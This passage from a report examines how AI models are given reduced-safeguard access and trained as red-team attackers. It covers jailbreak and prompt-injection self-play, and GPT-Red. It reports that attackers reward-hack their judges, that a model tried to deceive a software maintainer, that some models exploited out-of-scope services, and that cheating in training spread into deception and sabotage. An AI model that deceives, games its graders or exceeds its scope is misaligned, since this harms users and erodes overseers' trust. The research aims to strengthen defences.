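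Red may still refuse as usual after approval for reduced safeguards, because OpenAI applies them only once an administrator has enabled them and the user has selected them. On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator must also assign the access to a group of users. Anthropic warns that some refusals of permitted work will remain. The exercise log should record the model, the level of access and whether that access was on. Otherwise, refusals caused by a forgotten setting will look like timid play.

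Military organisers may also find it harder to get access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because others could more easily repurpose the capabilities. Both companies' programmes cover only cybersecurity, so they don't reduce refusals when a wargame designer asks about ambushes or nuclear strikes.

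#### Government versions and official tests

According to ITPro, Anthropic supplies US national security organisations with Claude Gov, a set of models that have modified guardrails and are suitable for classified material. The modified guardrails could prevent refusals that would otherwise stop a military exercise, but they would not by themselves give Red a Russian leader's aims or habits.

A supplier's terms can also restrict who may use a model and for what. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A defence organisation that builds its exercises around one supplier's model could lose its Red player over a dispute unrelated to those exercises.

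Official testers get access by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute switches off developers' cyber filters as standard practice when it measures what models can do in an attack. An exercise organiser who wants a strong Red needs similar conditions. Anthropic also gave the institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, several early versions of its classifiers, the programs that look for attempts to get around its safeguards, so that government testers could attack them. Those tests measure the protection around the model rather than its ability.

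Organisations without such agreements can use open-weight models, and some groups modify these so that they refuse even less.

### Wider access and the risk of misuse

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Individuals cannot apply for the highest access levels at either company, so an independent researcher may have weaker tools than a criminal.

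The opposing argument is that the restricted models are much better than earlier ones, so a stolen or misused account could do more damage. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same testing system. Both are OpenAI models, so the comparison doesn't show how far GPT-6 Cyber is ahead of the best open-weight model.

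A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let b be the benefit from giving access to one honest user, h the extra harm from giving it to one dishonest user, and q the chance that an approved applicant is dishonest. Admitting another applicant is worthwhile on average if:

**q < b ÷ (b + h)**

If one dishonest user does 999 times as much harm as one honest user does good, granting access does more good than harm only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 approved applicants are dishonest. The harm should include only what the attacker could not have done with an unrestricted model. The closer people think open-weight models are to the restricted ones, the lower they will estimate this harm and the more they will favour wider access over stricter checks. The companies' rules fit this reasoning, since they require more evidence as the permitted attacks become more dangerous.

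The calculation leaves out honest users whose models misbehave, which identity checks do not prevent. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and the AI Security Institute's filters were off when Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer. According to OpenAI figures relayed by ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting out-of-scope services in 99.93 per cent of tests without an added deployment prompt, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The older model therefore failed in about 1 test in 18, and organisations with Red access can still use it. Since OpenAI's tests and the institute's gave opposite results for Astra, organisers should wait for outside tests of GPT-6 Cyber before they loosen their network controls.

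Hiring an approved firm avoids part of the trade-off. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, a firm with separate permission can use the model on a customer's systems, but the customer never prompts it and receives only finished work reviewed by the firm's staff. OpenAI has a similar route through security vendors, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small company could this way face a strong Red in its exercise without holding an account that someone might steal.

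## Training models to play the adversary

If Red is still too weak with better instructions and wider access, a developer can train a model for the role, as Masukawa and colleagues did for network attacks. Most published work covers a narrower task, training models to write text that makes another language model misbehave.

### The game between attacker and defender

Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. One round has four steps:

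1. **Attack.** The attacker receives a goal, such as obtaining a harmful answer, and writes a prompt.
2. **Response.** The defender reads the prompt and replies.
3. **Judgement.** A judge, which can be another model or a simple program, scores the exchange for both sides.
4. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts both sides, so that successful attacks and good responses become more likely.

Researchers call this self-play when the two sides are copies or versions of one model. Each side faces an opponent that keeps improving. In the simplest version, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum:

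**min over A, max over D, of E[r(a, d)]**

A is the attacker's policy, the probability that it writes each possible prompt, and D is the defender's policy for replying. The attacker draws a prompt a from A, and the defender replies with d. The judge's score r(a, d) runs from −1 to 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe reply scores 0 or more. E is the average score over many rounds, which the defender tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize.

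The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

### One model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to one prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at an equilibrium. The proof counts a reply as safe if the judge rates it safe, and it doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

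Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and earns a bonus for keeping the request's original intent. The defender earns rewards for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The team trained five small models from the Qwen and Llama families. For the four that already had ordinary safety training, resistance to harmful requests improved by an average of 33 to 45 per cent. The headline figure of "up to 95%" matches the result for a Llama model whose rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests was already low, and fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. On WildJailbreak, a harder test made up of disguised harmful requests, the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 74.2 per cent of requests before training and 37.2 per cent afterwards.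 Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks reduced the figure only to 50.5 per cent, so the changing attacker helped.

The attackers also became more varied under self-play. An attacker trained against a defender that never changed used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic made up more than 30 per cent. An organiser who trains Red against one fixed defence could end up with a similarly narrow adversary.

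Liu and colleagues report that harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4 to 48.9 per cent for Self-RedTeam's 7B Qwen model. Two other teams tested the model and also found an improvement. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, measured a fall from 69.6 to 41.1 per cent. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, found a much smaller one, from 89.7 to 72.6 per cent. Different judges and test settings may explain some of the gap.

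### The case against a shared model

La Malfa and colleagues also criticise the theory behind Self-RedTeam. Their first criticism is that the proof of safety also covers a useless defender that refuses everything. This defender scores 0 whatever the attacker does, so the attacker can't lower its score. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply could score above 0, the defender can't raise its score either. Neither side gains by changing, so the game is at an equilibrium.

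A perfect defender, which replies safely to malicious prompts and helpfully to all others, can also be in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only malicious prompts. It also scores 0 there, so the score doesn't distinguish it from the useless defender.

This criticism is correct about the proof but applies less to the training, which penalises refusals of harmless requests. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues restrict the game to defenders that do not refuse such requests, which rules out the useless defender if the penalties are strong enough. Their measurements suggest that the penalties mostly work. After training, the 14B Qwen model still answered 96.9 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious. For a Llama model that started without refusals, the share fell from 99.2 to 80.6 per cent.

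The second criticism is that a model playing both sides may stop challenging itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A single set of weights, θ, produces both the attacks and the replies.
2. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely.
3. When an attack succeeds, training makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely.
4. All these changes affect the same weights, so improving the defender also changes the attacker.
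5. The two sets of changes interfere, and the model settles on attacks that it can already handle.

La Malfa and colleagues call the result self-consistency. They express step 4 with an approximation for a small training step:

**J_A(θ + η∇J_D) ≈ J_A(θ) + η(∇J_A · ∇J_D)**

J_A and J_D are the attacker's and defender's average rewards, and η is the step size. ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights raises a reward fastest. If the two directions oppose each other, their product is negative and improving the defender weakens the attacker.

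The formula shows that the roles can interfere, but it doesn't prove step 5, because the product could also be positive or close to zero. An attacker with its own weights would also learn to drop attacks that fail, so sharing weights doesn't cause step 2. The role instructions may be enough for one model to learn two different behaviours.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

The proposed remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains two adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour while it is switched on. Training for each role changes only that role's adapter. For the 14B model, the larger adapters tested have about 250 million parameters, less than 2 per cent of the model's size.

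The table gives the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests that produced harmful answers, as La Malfa and colleagues measured it.

| Qwen model | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Separate adapters were clearly better for the smallest model, but for the largest, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. That is some evidence against the theory, although a larger model may have more capacity to handle both roles. Self-RedTeam also retrained the whole model instead of using adapters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles. Testing a single adapter shared by both roles would help isolate it.

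The evidence is stronger for the attackers, which matter more to someone who needs a model to play Red. Against the original models, attackers with their own adapters succeeded on 35 of 100 harmful requests at 3B parameters and 24 at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded on 18 and 9. The separate attackers also did better against Self-RedTeam's defenders than Self-RedTeam's attackers did against theirs. With 100 requests, chance would seldom produce gaps this large.

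Training with adapters sometimes collapsed, and the model then wrote nonsense such as long rows of exclamation marks. The effect on harmless requests is also unclear. The paper gives two figures for how often the 7B defender answered them, 88.4 and 91.5 per cent, and the original model's 91.2 per cent falls between them. Other researchers nonetheless used the same basic design in *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents to withstand malicious instructions in the pages they read and gives each role its own adapter on a fixed model.

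### Two models and a judge that compares

Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as two completely separate models and drops the zero-sum rule. They argue that an attacker that wins whenever the defender fails can win too easily, by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker must instead make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

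The judge also works differently. Language models are poor at giving consistent scores but better at choosing between two options, so the judge compares two attacks along with the replies they produced. The method assumes that each attack x has a hidden quality R(x), and that the chance of x beating a second attack x′ is:

**P(x beats x′) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(x′) − R(x)))**

If two attacks are equally good, each wins half the time. Training makes the winning attack more likely relative to the losing one and penalizes the model for moving too far from the starting model. The defender learns the same way from pairs of replies.

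AdvGame's 7B Qwen defender gave harmful answers to 8.5 per cent of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam in the same tests. The Llama defender did about as well on harmful requests (6.4 per cent), but partly by refusing too much, as it answered only 69.9 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 98.8 per cent.

The ordinary Llama model would not write attacks, so the team used a version with its refusals removed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so a model that always refuses to play the attacker never produces an attack to reward. An organiser who wants to train a Red may therefore need to overcome refusals first.

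### GPT-Red

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger attacker. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injections, instructions that an outsider plants in an email, web page or file to turn an AI agent against its user. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to find weaknesses in its models before release and to train the models to resist such attacks.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained the attacker described in their paper *GPT-Red* from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. In the injection exercises, GPT-Red may change only a specified part of what the defender reads, such as one search result. It can try drafts on the defender, but only its final attack counts, and an attack that breaks the rules scores zero. The defender must resist the attack and also finish the user's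 task, so it can't win by doing nothing.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. With nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent.

The results below are all OpenAI's own claims. GPT-Red is for internal use only, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

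| OpenAI's claim | What limits it |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human red-teamers did so in 13% | GPT-Red could rehearse on the defender, which also greatly improved the results of GPT-5.5 without attack training |
| GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the same attacker |
| Sol fails one-sixth as often on the hardest direct test as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier | The two models may differ in other ways |
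| GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in sets kept out of its training | GPT-Red probably does not cover every kind of attack that people would invent |

The last two rows are better guides to how GPT-5.6 would cope with a new attacker than the 0.05 per cent figure. In a smaller experiment that supports the method, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against different attackers, and those facing an attacker that kept learning became the most robust. They also caution that GPT-Red's win over human red-teamers doesn't mean it is better than people in general, because people may find kinds of attack that it doesn't.

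### Beating the judge instead of the defender

Training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so an attacker can improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender was told not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

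An attacker can also raise its success rate by changing the task. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trained against a fixed defender kept the original intent of a request only about 60 per cent of the time, so its high success rate overstated its ability to do the assigned task.

Developers can reject invalid attacks before scoring them, as OpenAI and both academic teams do in some form. The type of judge also matters. When Paulus and colleagues replaced a judge that compared answers with one that scored each answer separately, the trained defender's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent, even though the training curves had looked better. The team takes this as a sign of reward hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a judge that scores inconsistently would also make training worse.

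Testing a trained model with a different judge can reveal whether it has learned to exploit errors in the judge it trained with. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a second judge and tested it with the first, and the safety gains remained. Organisers could do the same by training Red under one adjudicator and testing it under another. This check matters more for a trained Red than for an untrained one, because thousands of training rounds give it many chances to find an error that an untrained model would rarely come across.

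### Spread to other behaviour

Training a model to attack may also make it behave worse in other situations. In 2025, Betley and other researchers described such an effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them, and the model then gave harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class.

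Later that year, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more prone to deception and sabotage. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented the increase in deception and sabotage. If the same holds for adversary training, developers should tell the model that it is doing authorised testing, which would also be true. Neither experiment trained a model to play an attacker in exercises, so it is uncertain how much this would help.

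The self-play studies disagree about the risk of using one model as both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly must be unsafe as a defender. Self-RedTeam's models became safer after learning both roles. The argument and the result can both be true, because the safety tests measured how the models answered harmful requests but didn't check what they would do if a user gave them the attacker's instructions again.

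Training the attacker as a separate adapter offers some protection, since a developer can release the model without it. But developers can't tell from this separation how the attacker behaves while the adapter is on. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, and it mixed ordinary exercises into GPT-Red's training partly to keep the model honest. Its announcement gives no measurements of how GPT-Red behaves outside its role. An organiser who trains a model to play Red should compare it with the original model on ordinary tasks and on whether it stays within scope, since an attacker that has become generally deceptive might also falsify its report of the exercise.

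### Why short attacks say little about long plans

Most of these attackers learn from very short contests. Self-RedTeam's training used 26,000 requests, and each contest had at most one attack and one reply. The same number of two-sided wargames with 40 turns per side would require more than two million moves. Developers would also need a way to determine which of a side's 40 moves led to its victory, a problem that hardly arises when each side makes only one move.

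Even among text attacks, skill in short exchanges carries over only partly to longer ones. Self-RedTeam's training reduced the success rate of an attack method that plans over several turns from 76 to 66 per cent against its 14B defender. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks.

Scoring the adversary's play is a bigger obstacle. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but nobody can run a war to check whether a plan would have worked. A model trained to play Red using a model adjudicator's rulings, which Epstein found inconsistent, might learn to write plans that the adjudicator scores highly, whether or not they would work. A model trained as opposing counsel could likewise learn to make arguments that succeed with a simulated judge but that a real court would reject.

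Unlike GPT-Red, real commanders and lawyers can't rehearse against their actual opponent and discard the attempts that fail. Training that rewards only victory would also remove the mistakes and habits that make a simulated Russia resemble the real one.

Training is more promising where fixed rules decide the outcome and games are easy to repeat, as in the network simulator used for *Trident*. The simulated lawsuits in *LegalSim* are also easy to repeat, but they involve choosing procedural moves from a list, which is very different from arguing a case before a judge.
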